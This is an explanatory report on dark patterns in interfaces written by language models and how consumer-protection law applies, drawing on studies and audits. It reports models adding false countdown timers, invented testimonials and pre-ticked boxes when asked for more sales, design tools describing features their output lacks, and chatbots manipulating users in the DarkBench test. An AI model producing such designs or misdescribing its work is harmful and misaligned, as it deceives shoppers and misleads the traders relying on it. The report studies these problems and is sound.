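# Dark patterns in machine-generated interfaces and the reach of consumer-protection law

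## Dark patterns, interface generators and the question of responsibility

A dark pattern, or deceptive design, is an interface design that deceives, pressures or obstructs users into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order and a subscription that starts with one click but can only be cancelled by phone. For most of the web's history, a person designed these patterns or chose to install them. Software now writes web pages, checkout flows and consent screens, usually with a language model, and it can add dark patterns that nobody requested. This is awkward for consumer-protection law because its rules against misleading and unfair trading mostly developed around traders who decided what their customers would see.

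Suppose the owner of a small shoe shop asks a chatbot for a product page and gets a plain one. The owner then asks for a version that will sell more, and the chatbot adds a timer counting down to the end of a special offer. The deadline is false, because the timer restarts when it runs out and the price stays the same.

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) recruited 20 people to act as developers for a fictitious sneaker company and build pages with ChatGPT. Participants could state the business goal but not the means. The researchers excluded sessions in which someone mentioned a button or a colour, told ChatGPT to enlarge or highlight something, or used a word like "force". One reply still suggested a countdown timer, with lines such as "Offer ends soon!", to create a fear of missing out. The final pages included two timers, alongside prices, discounts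 and testimonials that ChatGPT had made up. This is partly because a fictitious shop has no real deadline to show, but a real owner who published such a page unchanged would be showing customers a false one.

### What counts as a dark pattern

The term "dark patterns" comes from a July 2010 blog post by Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer who was collecting material for a conference talk. *Dark Patterns* (Brignull, 2010) distinguished bad design caused by laziness or mistakes from designs made carefully, with "a solid understanding of human psychology", to trick people. His examples included low-cost airlines that slip insurance into the basket and mailing lists that require a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. He left out plain scams because he wanted the tricks of otherwise respectable companies. The list was never meant as science, and he later called it "more of a rallying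 cry to action" in Deceptive Patterns' *Part 3*.

Brignull's definition assumes a designer who knows what the trick is for. The shoe shop's clock hardly qualifies, since neither the owner nor anyone else set out to fool a customer. Later definitions dropped this assumption. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes design choices that subvert, impair or distort a user's ability to choose freely, "regardless of the designer's intent". *Dark commercial patterns* (2022), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines the practices by their effect on "consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice", and notes that a dark pattern may have no human designer where an algorithm optimises the interface.

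Other elements of the definition are disputed besides intent. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, reviewed the definitions then in use and found a set of related concerns but no single idea common to them all. Deception does not account for every dark pattern. A decline button that reads "No thanks, I prefer paying full price" shames the customer openly, and a prompt that returns every day wears people down without telling them anything false.

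The line between dark patterns and ordinary selling is also unclear. A true notice that two pairs are left, or a countdown to a real deadline, may help a shopper. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz proposed a numerical test, which the OECD report describes. Under this test, a design is a dark pattern if it more than doubles the share of people who accept an offer, compared with a neutral version of the page. But every layout puts something first, and some researchers doubt that a choice can be presented neutrally.

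Most of these arguments don't apply to the shoe shop's clock because it displays false information. Many generated designs are harder to classify, and the terminology adds to the difficulty. Brignull points out in *Chapter 1. A primer on design industry terminology* that "deceptive" has a narrow technical meaning in US federal law. A page can therefore contain what designers call a deceptive design without amounting to a deceptive practice under that law.

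### The main families

Researchers and regulators have published many lists of dark patterns. Gray and colleagues collected 262 named patterns and categories from 11 sources, five of them reports by public authorities. They grouped the ones that described the same thing into a three-level hierarchy of five broad strategies, 25 angles of attack and 35 specific techniques.

Sneaking hides or delays information that would have changed the customer's mind. Brignull's airline insurance example is the standard case. Obstruction makes a task, usually leaving a service, harder than it needs to be, as when a customer who joined online must telephone to cancel.

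Interface interference gives one option an unfair visual advantage. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pop-up with a prominent blue button for a free trial that later becomes a paid membership, and a small "x" to decline. Forced action requires the user to do something extra before continuing. *Types of dark patterns*, a guide from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), gives the example of a news site that requires readers to create an account before they can open an article.

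Gray and colleagues call the remaining family social engineering, though social pressure is a plainer name. These patterns use invented reviews, "only 2 left" labels and countdown clocks to exploit people's wish to do as others do and their fear of missing out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, includes the shoe shop's device in its own list as a baseless countdown timer, a clock that "just goes away or resets when it times out".

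The OECD counts seven families instead of five, because it lists nagging, urgency and social proof (claims about what other customers are doing) separately. Gray and colleagues put nagging under forced action and the other two under social engineering. The difference matters little, and real pages mix the families.

Estimates of how common dark patterns are depend on which sites are studied and how. The OECD report cites a 2019 crawl that found them on 11.1% of about 11,000 shopping sites, and a European Commission study that found them on 97% of 75 popular sites and apps. The crawler read only the text of product and cart pages, so it missed anything done with colour or layout, and popular sites tend to have more dark patterns. In a 2024 sweep by the FTC and partner agencies abroad, which Ersoy and colleagues cite, nearly 76% of the sites and apps had at least one possible dark pattern.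 Whatever the true figure, language models learn page design from a web that contains many dark patterns.

### Conversion rates and A/B tests

Online shops judge a page largely by its conversion rate, the share of visitors who take the action the business wants, such as buying or subscribing. If 10,000 people open a shoe shop's page and 300 buy, the rate is 3%.

An A/B test compares two versions of a page by showing each to a randomly chosen group of visitors. Suppose 10,000 people see the page without the clock and 300 buy, while another 10,000 see it with the clock and 360 buy. Because the groups were chosen at random, the shop can attribute most of the difference to the clock, allowing for luck, and will probably keep it. But the shop can't tell from these numbers why the extra 60 people bought. Some may have liked the reminder. Others may have believed in the deadline, and their purchases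 are mistaken sales, meaning purchases they would not have made if the design had been clear.

Online shops run such tests on small details, and the OECD mentions the position of a "Buy" button, the colour of a banner and the default payment method. A department store can rearrange its shelves, but it cannot easily show different layouts to two random halves of the same afternoon's customers and compare sales.

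### Three kinds of interface generator

An interface generator is software that automatically produces pages, components or whole user flows. The most important legal difference between these products is whether anyone can look at a design before a customer sees it.

The most familiar interface generators write code from a prompt. Building software this way, by describing it in ordinary language, is called "vibe coding". Lin, in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, a research proposal from June 2026, divides these tools by the work they take over. Cursor works inside a programmer's existing code, v0.dev produces polished components and layouts, and Framer AI builds entire sites for people who do not program. Lin suggests that with such tools deception becomes "an inherited trait rather than a conscious choice", but the proposal contains no results that test this. Shin, Gao and colleagues (2026),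 in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, describe a related tendency of generative AI to reproduce the dominant style conventions.

A tool of this kind produces the page as a file before any customer arrives, so the shoe shop's owner can open it and click around, and a programmer can read the code to see how the countdown clock works. A clock with a real deadline counts down to a date, while a baseless one typically starts from a fixed length, say fifteen minutes, each time the page loads.

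Other platforms generate variants and test them on live visitors. The trader sets a goal, normally a higher conversion rate. The software writes several versions of a headline or a checkout step, shows them to different visitors, sends more traffic to whichever sells best and writes new versions based on it. In 2022 the OECD expected this kind of autonomous experimentation to gradually replace tests run by people, and warned that without human involvement the tests might lack proper oversight. The trader may still be able to inspect every version, but doing so takes effort when dozens are running at once, and the best-selling version may already have produced many sales before anyone reviews it.

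A runtime-generated interface goes further because the software composes it at the moment of use, possibly differently for each visitor. Pandey (2026), in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces*, imagines consent dialogs reworded based on a visitor's earlier clicks and sales prompts that become soothing or urgent depending on the visitor's mood. Pandey asserts more than the paper demonstrates, so it is weak evidence that shops already work this way. In 2022, the OECD found no robust evidence that businesses commonly aimed dark patterns at individuals' weaknesses, but thought this likely to change as they collected more data. If such pages do spread, a trader could be responsible for screens that only one customer ever saw.

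A chatbot that talks a customer into a purchase raises a related problem. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) separates the two problems, using "LLM dark patterns" only for manipulation through conversation with a large language model (LLM). Generated pages manipulate through buttons, defaults, layout and fixed text, which can be identified on the screen.

### Who stands behind the page

Several businesses usually contribute to a generated page. The model developer trained the underlying language model. The tool supplier sells or hosts the generator. The deploying trader, here the shoe shop, shows the page to consumers. The page may also appear on a hosting platform, such as an online marketplace.

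One company can fill more than one of these roles. A shop that uses ChatGPT directly gets both model and tool from OpenAI. The chain can be longer, because some software companies resell another firm's AI site builder under their own name. The shop's owner may then never have heard of the company whose model wrote the clock. Duda's blog post *The four debts of AI-generated websites as a product* warns that such resellers have less control over the underlying infrastructure, though Duda has a rival product to promote.

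Outside companies supplied dark patterns to websites before language models existed. According to the OECD, the crawl of 11,000 shopping sites found 22 third-party companies whose plug-ins and marketing services helped put dark patterns on 1,066 of the sites. Some openly advertised the ability to create fake messages about other customers' purchases. A shop owner who installed one of those products had at least read the seller's description of it, whereas an owner who asks a general-purpose tool for a better page may have no warning that the result will contain dark patterns.

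Krauß and colleagues asked their 20 participants who should answer for the consequences of the finished design. Seventeen named the person who had written the prompts, which meant themselves, and two named the shop owner. When asked who had created the design, eight said ChatGPT, seven said they had, and four said both. Some participants therefore accepted responsibility for a design they credited to ChatGPT. These are the views of 20 people about a fictional shop, and they do not determine who is legally responsible.

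The Queensland Government's *Identifying dark patterns in your business practices* also advises firms to make fair choices, whether they run their own website or rely on another company to do it.

The opposite worry is that nobody will be held responsible. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) borrow the philosopher Andreas Matthias's phrase "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning system behaves in ways that traditional liability rules were not designed to handle. They are writing about chatbots, but similar excuses could arise in the case of the shoe shop. The owner could say they never asked for a clock, the supplier that it never saw the shop, and the developer that it trained a model that can write almost anything.

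### Four questions

Whether consumer law reaches the clock is really four questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

1. Can the design arise without intent? The sneaker experiment suggests that it can, and larger audits point the same way: Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of 1,080 shop components that language models had generated.

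2. Does the rule need intent? If an authority must show that somebody meant to mislead, the owner has a decent defence. An effect-based rule takes that defence away, because a design breaches it by what it does or is likely to do to consumers, whatever its maker intended. The preamble to the EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, speaks of practices that distort choice "either purposefully or in effect".

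3. Whom does the rule address? A rule can do without intent and still miss the shoe shop, if it binds only online platforms and the shop sells from its own site. It can also catch the shop and leave untouched the supplier whose tool puts the same clock on a thousand other pages.

4. Can anyone prove the breach? A consumer who complains about a fixed page can send a screenshot, and an investigator can load the page and watch the clock reset. If the software has since replaced the page, or composed it for that one visitor, the investigator may find nothing there. Narwane and colleagues want audits that follow interactions over time in place of static screenshots, and for that somebody has to be recording when the clock appears.

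## Dark patterns that language models add without being asked

A shoe shop owner asked a language model for a page that would sell more, and the model added a false countdown clock. The request specified higher sales but left nearly every other detail of the page open. The model had learned to write web pages from existing ones, and shops use such clocks to increase sales.

### From a neutral request to a deceptive page

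A language model produces a web page by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Its training data include many existing pages, as well as articles on how to design and market them. Once the text so far looks like a shop's product page, the model is likely to add what such pages usually contain, such as a price and a "Buy now" button. It is also likely to add low-stock notices, because real shops use so many.

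The OECD's figure of 11.1% of shopping sites with dark patterns comes from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019). A crawler opened about 53,000 product pages on English-language sites, put products in the cart and went on to the checkout, collecting text along the way. The researchers then read through groups of similar phrases and identified 1,818 dark patterns. The most common were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393), messages about other customers' activity (313) and decline buttons that shame the customer (169).

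To test the timers, the researchers sent the crawler back every four hours for five days. In 157 cases, or two in five, the same offer continued after the timer reset or ran out. A model that reproduces a typical shop timer could therefore easily reproduce a baseless one. A baseless timer is also easier to write, since it needs no information about the shop's actual offers.

Models have learned marketing theory as well as code. In the sneaker experiment, Krauß and colleagues recorded ChatGPT proposing the message "Over 10,000 units sold!" for a shoe that did not exist, and adding that "people are often guided by what others buy".

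Krauß et al. and Lin both attribute the dark patterns to training data. This is plausible, but neither tested it, for example by comparing a model trained on pages with dark patterns to one trained on pages without them. Models presumably trained on much the same web pages also differ in how often they produce these designs, so later stages of training probably matter too.

Software has room to imitate because a short request leaves most design choices open. "Make a product page for my sneakers" doesn't specify the colours, the order of the products, the wording of the buttons or which boxes start out ticked, so the software has to choose. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), 73 graduate students each chose a different real business, such as a bakery, gym or nail salon, and built it a website with Lovable, a service that turns a plain-language description into a finished site. The students had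 to collect feedback from the business and its prospective customers, and their grades depended on the result. The 73 sites still fell into about a dozen recurring designs.

That study examined appearance, not deception, but defaults that can make a gym's page look like a bakery's can presumably also determine whether a page has a countdown clock. Lovable returns a single design, so the owner never sees versions with and without the clock side by side. Shin and colleagues, who examined six such tools, argue that commercial pressures in interface design encourage lay creators to accept whatever the tools produce.

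When a prompt leaves these choices open but asks for more sales, the model is more likely to use urgency, scarcity and customer reviews, because much of the writing about raising online sales recommends them. Two experiments give an idea of how much more likely.

### Twenty sneaker pages

Krauß and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4o. Ten built a product catalogue and tried to get customers to prefer the company's own shoe, "The Schu". Another ten built a checkout with a newsletter sign-up and tried to get more people to subscribe. Everyone first asked for a basic page and then asked twice, in their own words, for one that would better achieve their goal. These 20 sessions were left from the 50 the researchers collected. They discarded the other 30, some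 because the participant had dictated design details and others because the files were incomplete or in the wrong format.

Of the 20 basic pages, 14 contained no dark patterns. The other six had fairly mild ones, mostly a highlighted product or the company's own shoe listed first. After the two requests for better results, every page had at least one dark pattern, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The catalogues had about twice as many as the checkouts. In the first version of one catalogue, the worst feature was a banner that moved up and down. Two rounds later, the catalogue had fake testimonials, low-stock and high-demand messages, a discount, a limited-time offer and a comparison table with invented data.

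Across the 20 final pages, the researchers counted 18 discounts, 17 cases of exaggerated visual prominence, 11 testimonials and 11 limited-time messages. They also found seven low-stock messages, four newsletter sign-ups hidden in the checkout and two buttons worded to shame customers for declining.

The number of clean pages fell from 14 to none, but the experiment had no comparison group in which people asked ChatGPT for two rounds of improvement without a sales goal. Repeated requests for improvement may add clutter of every kind, even without a sales goal.

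ChatGPT was open about its methods. In one reply, it said that the new version would use "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". When a participant complained that the site was still not selling enough of The Schu, ChatGPT made the rival shoes smaller and duller and said so. Only one of the 20 conversations contained anything like a warning. ChatGPT suggested ticking the newsletter box in advance but added that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". It did not mention that the design might be unfair or unlawful. In three other conversations, ChatGPT hinted that some content was made up, for example by telling the participant to change the review text "to reflect actual customer feedback if available", and the remaining 16 contained no caution of any kind.

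These explanations make it harder to assume that the trader is innocent. An owner who publishes the page without reading the reply may not know what the clock is for, but one who has read that it will "create a fear of missing out" does, even though ChatGPT suggested it. Most participants seemed untroubled. Seventeen were satisfied with their pages, and when the researchers asked directly about morality, only four objected to the fake reviews or the pressure on customers.

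The researchers also replayed the prompts from five GPT-4o sessions on two other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced between two and six dark patterns per final page and Gemini 1.5 Flash between none and two, while GPT-4o had produced between one and nine. Gemini sometimes described changes that it then failed to make, which kept its count down. The comparison also favors Claude and Gemini because the five sessions included three in which GPT-4o had done especially badly. Claude gave the study's only explicit warning about law and ethics while supplying what it called "several aggressive tactics" for gaining subscribers.

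### An audit of 1,080 shop components

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 without participants, sending standard requests directly to the models. Each request asked for one component, a self-contained piece of a page such as a shopping cart. Each model produced 15 types of component six times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,080 components.

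The instructions differed only in whose interests they stressed, and none mentioned deception. They went into the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's request. The baseline version mentioned nobody's interests. The business version added nine rules drawn from ordinary sales targets, such as maximising revenue, conversion rate and time on the site and minimising abandoned carts. The user version added seven rules of good usability, such as clear feedback and visible functions.

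Four people with a background in interaction design labelled the components by hand, using Gray and colleagues' hierarchy of dark patterns. At first they disagreed a lot, so they wrote a handbook with stricter criteria. Their agreement then averaged 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A pattern counted only if at least two of them had marked it.

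The 55.8% figure above represents 603 components with at least one dark pattern, and 330 components (30.6%) had two or more. When no interests were specified, 52.5% of components had at least one. The business rules raised that rate to 68.3%, a statistically significant increase. The sneaker experiment lacked this kind of comparison, between components generated from the same request with and without sales targets. The usability rules lowered the rate to 46.7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

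Sales targets also produced more dark patterns per component. The labellers counted 504 under the business rules and 294 in the baseline, and most of the extra ones were interface interference.

DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta at 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.7%. Only DeepSeek's differences from Grok and Gemini were statistically significant.

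The frequency of dark patterns depended far more on the type of component than on the model. All 72 banners for current deals contained a dark pattern, as did 95.8% of membership sign-ups, 81.9% of membership cancellations and 81.9% of account-creation forms. The figure was only 6.9% for order tracking and 5.6% for search panels. Dark patterns were most common where a shop wants customers to spend money, share personal details or stay. A shop owner who has time to check only part of a generated site should start with those components.

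The labellers found shopping carts that did not let customers remove items, and cancellation screens whose only option was to pause the membership. Several sign-in windows had no close button. One cancellation screen warned that customers who left might permanently lose their promotional price. In 24 cases, mostly in product lists, a high rating appeared without the number of customers it was based on.

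### Instructions that ask for restraint

In a second study, Chen and colleagues looked for a prompt that would prevent these designs. They tested three new sets of instructions on six component types, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the models with the highest and lowest rates. The shortest set was an instruction to "avoid any deceptive or manipulative design patterns". A longer one defined what counts as deceptive in six rules, including one against hiding information that could affect a decision. The third didn't mention deception and instead gave twelve rules based on human values, including privacy, informed consent, autonomy and helping users feel calm.

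Each model made 36 components under each set of instructions, and the table shows how many of them contained a dark pattern. The first two rows reuse the matching components from the first study.

| Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22 | 17 | 54.2% |
| Usability rules | 19 | 22 | 56.9% |
| "Avoid deceptive designs" | 17 | 18 | 48.6% |
| Six-rule definition of deception | 16 | 17 | 45.8% |
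| Twelve human-values rules | 11 | 17 | 38.9% |

The human-values rules did best, with a rate 15.3 percentage points below the baseline. The models' explanations suggest how these rules worked. For instance, the rule on informed consent led to a "View Details" button instead of "Buy Now" on a product card, and the rule about calm led to plainer colours.

This result is weaker than it looks. A test across all five rows gave a p-value of 0.21, so differences at least this large would turn up about one time in five even if the instructions had no effect. All of the improvement came from Gemini, whose count halved, while DeepSeek's did not change. With only 36 components per cell, there is too little data to tell whether values-based prompts work in general or happened to suit one model.

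Of the instructions in the table, a trader would most likely copy the short one, which asks for an honest page, but nearly half of the components it produced still contained a dark pattern. Having a model repair the page afterwards is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o removed the code behind possible dark patterns in 45% of cases and sometimes added new ones.

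### What the labels count

Both studies rely on people to judge what is deceptive, and some of their judgments are debatable. The largest group in the audit, 226 of 1,061 dark patterns, involved colour, typically a red or orange button that the model described as a way to create urgency. Few shoppers would consider a red button on its own a trick. Another 114 cases involved missing information, often a sign-up form with no privacy notice. On a real site, the notice might be elsewhere on the page, where a labeller looking at a single component would not see it.

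Krauß and colleagues also added four patterns of their own to the existing hierarchy and conceded that these were arguable. The four account for 30 of the 101 dark patterns on the final pages, including all 18 discounts and six cases in which the shop's own shoe came first, although every catalogue has to list some product first.

A stricter definition would shrink the numbers further. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026), a review of the field, keeps Brignull's requirement that dark patterns be intentional and classifies flaws due to inexperience as "anti-patterns". By that standard, most of the designs in these two studies might not count, although a customer who hurries to beat a false deadline is affected the same way whether or not anyone intended the deception.

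A subtler problem is that many of the audit's labels rest on the models' explanations of their designs. The labellers often could not judge a component from its picture alone, so Chen and colleagues asked each model to describe the design and explain what would make the component appear and how visitors could use it. A sign-up form counted as forced registration, for example, if the model wrote that it would pop up after a customer added something to the cart and mentioned no way to close it. But the components contained no JavaScript, the programming language that makes web pages react to visitors, so a trader who copied the code would get a harmless form without the pop-up behaviour.

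A model's description of a page is also unreliable. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compared five design tools' descriptions of 120 generated interfaces with the interfaces themselves. On average, about a quarter of the stated design choices were missing, as were about a third of the stated interactive functions. If the tools in the audit were similar, some of the forced registrations it reported existed only in the explanations. The audit may also have missed some dark patterns because of the lack of JavaScript, since it could not have caught a clock that resets.

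Neither study shows whether language models are worse than human designers. Chen and colleagues compared their results with the 2019 crawl by Mathur and colleagues. Interface interference made up 63.2% of the dark patterns in generated components but only 5.6% of those on existing sites, where social pressure made up 91%. They conclude that models rely more on visual tricks than people do. But the crawler read only text and found visual tricks largely by chance, so it would have recorded few of them however common they were. Isolated components also leave little room for testimonials, which appeared often on the full pages in the sneaker experiment. A fair comparison would need the same labellers to review components made by people, which nobody had them do.

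### Invented reviews and real customers

Krauß and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess whether claims about prices, discounts and reviews were correct, because the sneaker company was fictitious. Of their 101 dark patterns, 57 are factual claims, such as a discount, a stock level or a testimonial, which a careful trader could replace with true statements or delete. The other 44 involve layout and procedure, such as a pre-ticked box or a pop-up that blocks the exit, and would remain even if every word on the page were accurate.

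The audit's instructions also encouraged invented content. Chen and colleagues told the models to make each component closely resemble a real shop's and not to use general placeholder text. A model that has to fill a banner with "current deals" for a fictional shop must make the deals up. If real shops are full of dark patterns, asking a model to imitate them also somewhat encourages those patterns. However, real owners want roughly the same thing, a page that looks like other shops' pages and is ready to publish.

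The number of owners who replace the invented parts before publishing is unknown, and it may be the most important missing figure. A review signed by a plausible customer doesn't look like a placeholder the way a line of dummy Latin does. Both experiments stopped before publication, so no customer saw the pages, and the counts don't measure how many people would have bought something by mistake.

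One test suggests that some types of dark pattern affect people much more than others. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) secretly altered 55 live consumer sites and gave 29 people tasks to complete on them. The participants avoided misleading visual emphasis, shaming, forced actions and fake social proof more than 85% of the time, but avoided pre-selected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. If this holds more widely, a pre-ticked newsletter box may change far more decisions than the bright buttons that make up much of the audit's totals.

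But people who follow a researcher's instructions already know what they are supposed to do, so the test can't show whether pressure would have led them to buy. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which false countdowns and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older consumers.

### Manipulation in conversation is a different measurement

Another much-cited figure for dark patterns in language models, 48%, comes from a test of chatbots and is easy to confuse with the audit's 55.8%. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) put 660 prompts to 14 models and checked the replies for six kinds of manipulation, including favouring the developer's own products and posing as a friend to keep the user talking. Three of the 14 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also judged all the replies, and human experts reviewed the samples. Judges may favour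 models from their own family, as the Gemini judge rated Gemini models more leniently on brand bias than the other two judges did. On average, 48% of the conversations contained the kind of manipulation under test, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

These prompts were adversarial: the researchers wrote them to provoke the behaviour. The 48% therefore measures how readily models produce it when provoked, while the audit's baseline shows what they do with an ordinary request. The categories also differ, even where they share a name. In a checkout, sneaking means something like slipping insurance into the basket. In *DarkBench* it means changing the sense of a text that the user asked the chatbot to summarise or rephrase, and it was the most frequent problem, at 79%.

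A model that uses few dark patterns in conversation does not seem to use fewer when it designs pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of dark patterns among the 14 models in *DarkBench* but put up to six on a sneaker page. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a much higher rate, 53%, but never put more than two on a page. Five pages per model is weak evidence, but traders have no reason to treat a chatbot's manipulation score as a guide to the pages it will write.

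Researchers increasingly study conversational manipulation as a separate subject. Narwane and colleagues argue that chatbots move deception from visible interface tricks into everyday conversation. According to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*, researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, have listed 37 dark patterns for chatbots alone.

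### Newer models and app builders

The audit's figures describe models from the first half of 2025, and the sneaker experiment used one from 2024. Their developers have since replaced all of them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the models and app builders that shops use at the end of 2026. The closest recent work is the July 2026 study by Imteyaz and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, v0 and Bolt but did not look for dark patterns. They found that different tools produced pages with similar looks and layouts from the same request, so an owner who switches tools may get much the same page. Lin has proposed an audit of code-writing agents, visual generators and low-code builders, which would fill the gap.

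The older results give reasons to expect both more and fewer dark patterns from newer models. Chen and colleagues note that the two models built for step-by-step reasoning, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates, and reasoning models have since become standard. But Gemini also responded best to instructions, and newer models generally follow instructions more closely. They may therefore produce fewer dark patterns when asked to avoid them, and more when asked only to increase sales.

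The supplier of an app builder also gives the model instructions, through the system prompt. In the audit, changing only the system prompt raised the rate of dark patterns from 46.7% to 68.3%. A supplier that tells its model to build pages that convert well could therefore be adding dark patterns to the site of an owner who asked only for a shoe shop.

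## Why optimising for conversion favours deceptive designs

A supplier that tells its model to build pages that convert well gives it an instruction but no feedback on the results. The models that Chen and colleagues audited received sales targets but no data on whether a component had sold anything. Platforms that test pages on live visitors collect that data and use it to decide what the next visitor sees. A language model may add a dark pattern only occasionally, by imitating existing shops, but if that version sells best, the platform will show it to everyone.

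### Generate, test, keep, repeat

On these testing platforms, a language model writes several versions of a page. The platform shows them to visitors and keeps the one that sells best, and the model writes new versions based on that version. The process then repeats.

*A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing* (2025) describes a system in which a language model receives a visitor's profile and details of the situation, then writes two versions of the content. Feedback from clicks and purchases steers what it writes next.

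The loop produces so many versions that even a rare design is likely to turn up. Suppose one in ten of a model's pages has a countdown clock with a false deadline. An owner who asks for a single page probably won't get the clock, but among 20 independently generated pages, at least one will have it about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the clock raises sales, the test will tend to select it, even though nothing in the system represents the idea of deceiving anyone.

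The number of visitors limits how fast the optimisation loop can run, and a small shop may need months to attract 10,000. *AgentA/B* (2025) proposes avoiding this wait by sending language-model agents with different personas through a live website before real customers see the design. The agents' results pointed in the same direction as those of a large parallel test with people.

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) work out when simulated results can stand in for human ones. They consider it unrealistic to expect simulated and human results to match outright, so they calibrate the simulated responses against data from people. If those data are purchases, the simulation will predict purchases, including those made by mistake.

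### Wanted sales and mistaken sales

A page's total sales have two parts:

sales = wanted sales + mistaken sales

The conversion rate is the number of sales divided by the number of visitors. A shop's records normally show only total sales, without separating the purchases customers wanted from those they made by mistake. One more mistaken sale raises the total exactly as much as one more wanted sale, so software that maximises the total favours neither. It will even select a design that loses wanted sales if that design gains a larger number of mistaken ones.

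Suppose the shoe shop tests an honest page against a deceptive one, with 10,000 visitors each. These numbers are invented:

| | Honest page | Deceptive page |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted sales | 291 | 270 |
| Mistaken sales | 9 | 120 |
| All sales | 300 | 390 |
| Conversion rate | 3.0% | 3.9% |

The honest page still has a few mistaken sales, because some people will misread any page. The deceptive page has many more. It also has 21 fewer wanted sales, perhaps because its false clock puts some customers off.

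To see whether the difference could be luck, the platform divides it by its standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation. Across both pages, 3.45% of visitors bought something, so the calculation is:

z = (0.039 − 0.030) / √(0.0345 × 0.9655 × 2/10,000) ≈ 3.5

If the two pages sold equally well, a gap this large would appear in only about one test in 2,000. The platform therefore keeps the deceptive page, which is the right choice when judged by conversion alone.

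When only wanted sales are counted, the page without the clock does better, 291 to 270. But this gap of 21 sales is much harder to distinguish from chance, with a z-score of only 0.9. At the same rates, each page would need about 47,500 visitors for the difference to reach the usual standard of significance. Even a shop that knew which sales were mistaken would detect the clock's increase in total sales long before it could confirm the drop in wanted sales.

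Another option is to charge the trader for mistaken sales. Let *c* be the cost of each one, measured in sales, so that *c* = 1 cancels the whole benefit of the sale:

score = wanted sales + mistaken sales − *c* × mistaken sales

The honest page scores 300 − 9*c* and the deceptive page 390 − 120*c*, where *c* is the charge for each mistaken sale, measured in sales. The honest page scores higher only if *c* is above 90/111, or about 0.81. If the clock had driven no customers away, all the extra sales would have been mistaken, and *c* would have had to be above 1 for the honest page to score higher.

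Refunds are the obvious example of such a charge, but they can easily be too small to change the result. If 30% of misled buyers claim a refund and each refund cancels one sale, *c* is 0.3, and the deceptive page still scores higher, at 354 to 297.3. At that refund rate, each refund would have to cost the shop as much as 2.7 sales to reverse the result.

### How much dark patterns increase sales

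The example assumes that deceptive designs increase conversion. Dark patterns are common, which suggests that they work, but Strahilevitz (2022) warned in slides also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* that their prevalence does not prove it.

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested deceptive designs in randomised experiments on large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census. The participants thought they were taking a survey. The survey's main questions, on privacy, were decoys, according to deceptive.design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined*. Near the end, participants learned that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan. The steps for declining it differed between a control group, a group shown mild dark patterns and one shown aggressive ones. Participants believed their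 own money was at stake, although the researchers took no payments and explained the experiment afterwards.

People in the mild group were more than twice as likely as the control group to stay enrolled, and people in the aggressive group were almost four times as likely.

These ratios also give a rough estimate of mistaken sales. If the control version was clear, and everyone who would have accepted it would also have accepted the others, then more than half of the enrolments in the mild group and nearly three quarters in the aggressive group were mistaken. The share on the shoe shop's deceptive page is only 31%.

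However, a shop should not expect its own sales to quadruple, because nobody in the experiment had gone looking for identity-theft protection, while people who open a shoe shop's page are often already thinking of buying shoes. *Dark patterns in online shopping* found that every dark pattern it tested in a hypothetical online shop increased impulsive buying, but again no one spent real money.

Ordinary improvements to a large shop tend to be much smaller. *PageLLM* (2025) describes a new system for arranging a shopping search engine's results. In a test with more than 10 million users, half received the new system for just over a week. Purchases per user rose by 1.01% and the value of goods sold by 0.44%. The comparison with an identity-theft plan is crude, but when most honest changes add a percent or less, a dark pattern that adds even 10% will easily outperform them in a test.

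### Training the model on clicks

A platform can choose among a language model's pages without changing the model. A company can also train the model on the results so that it writes high-performing text from the start. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that receive high scores.

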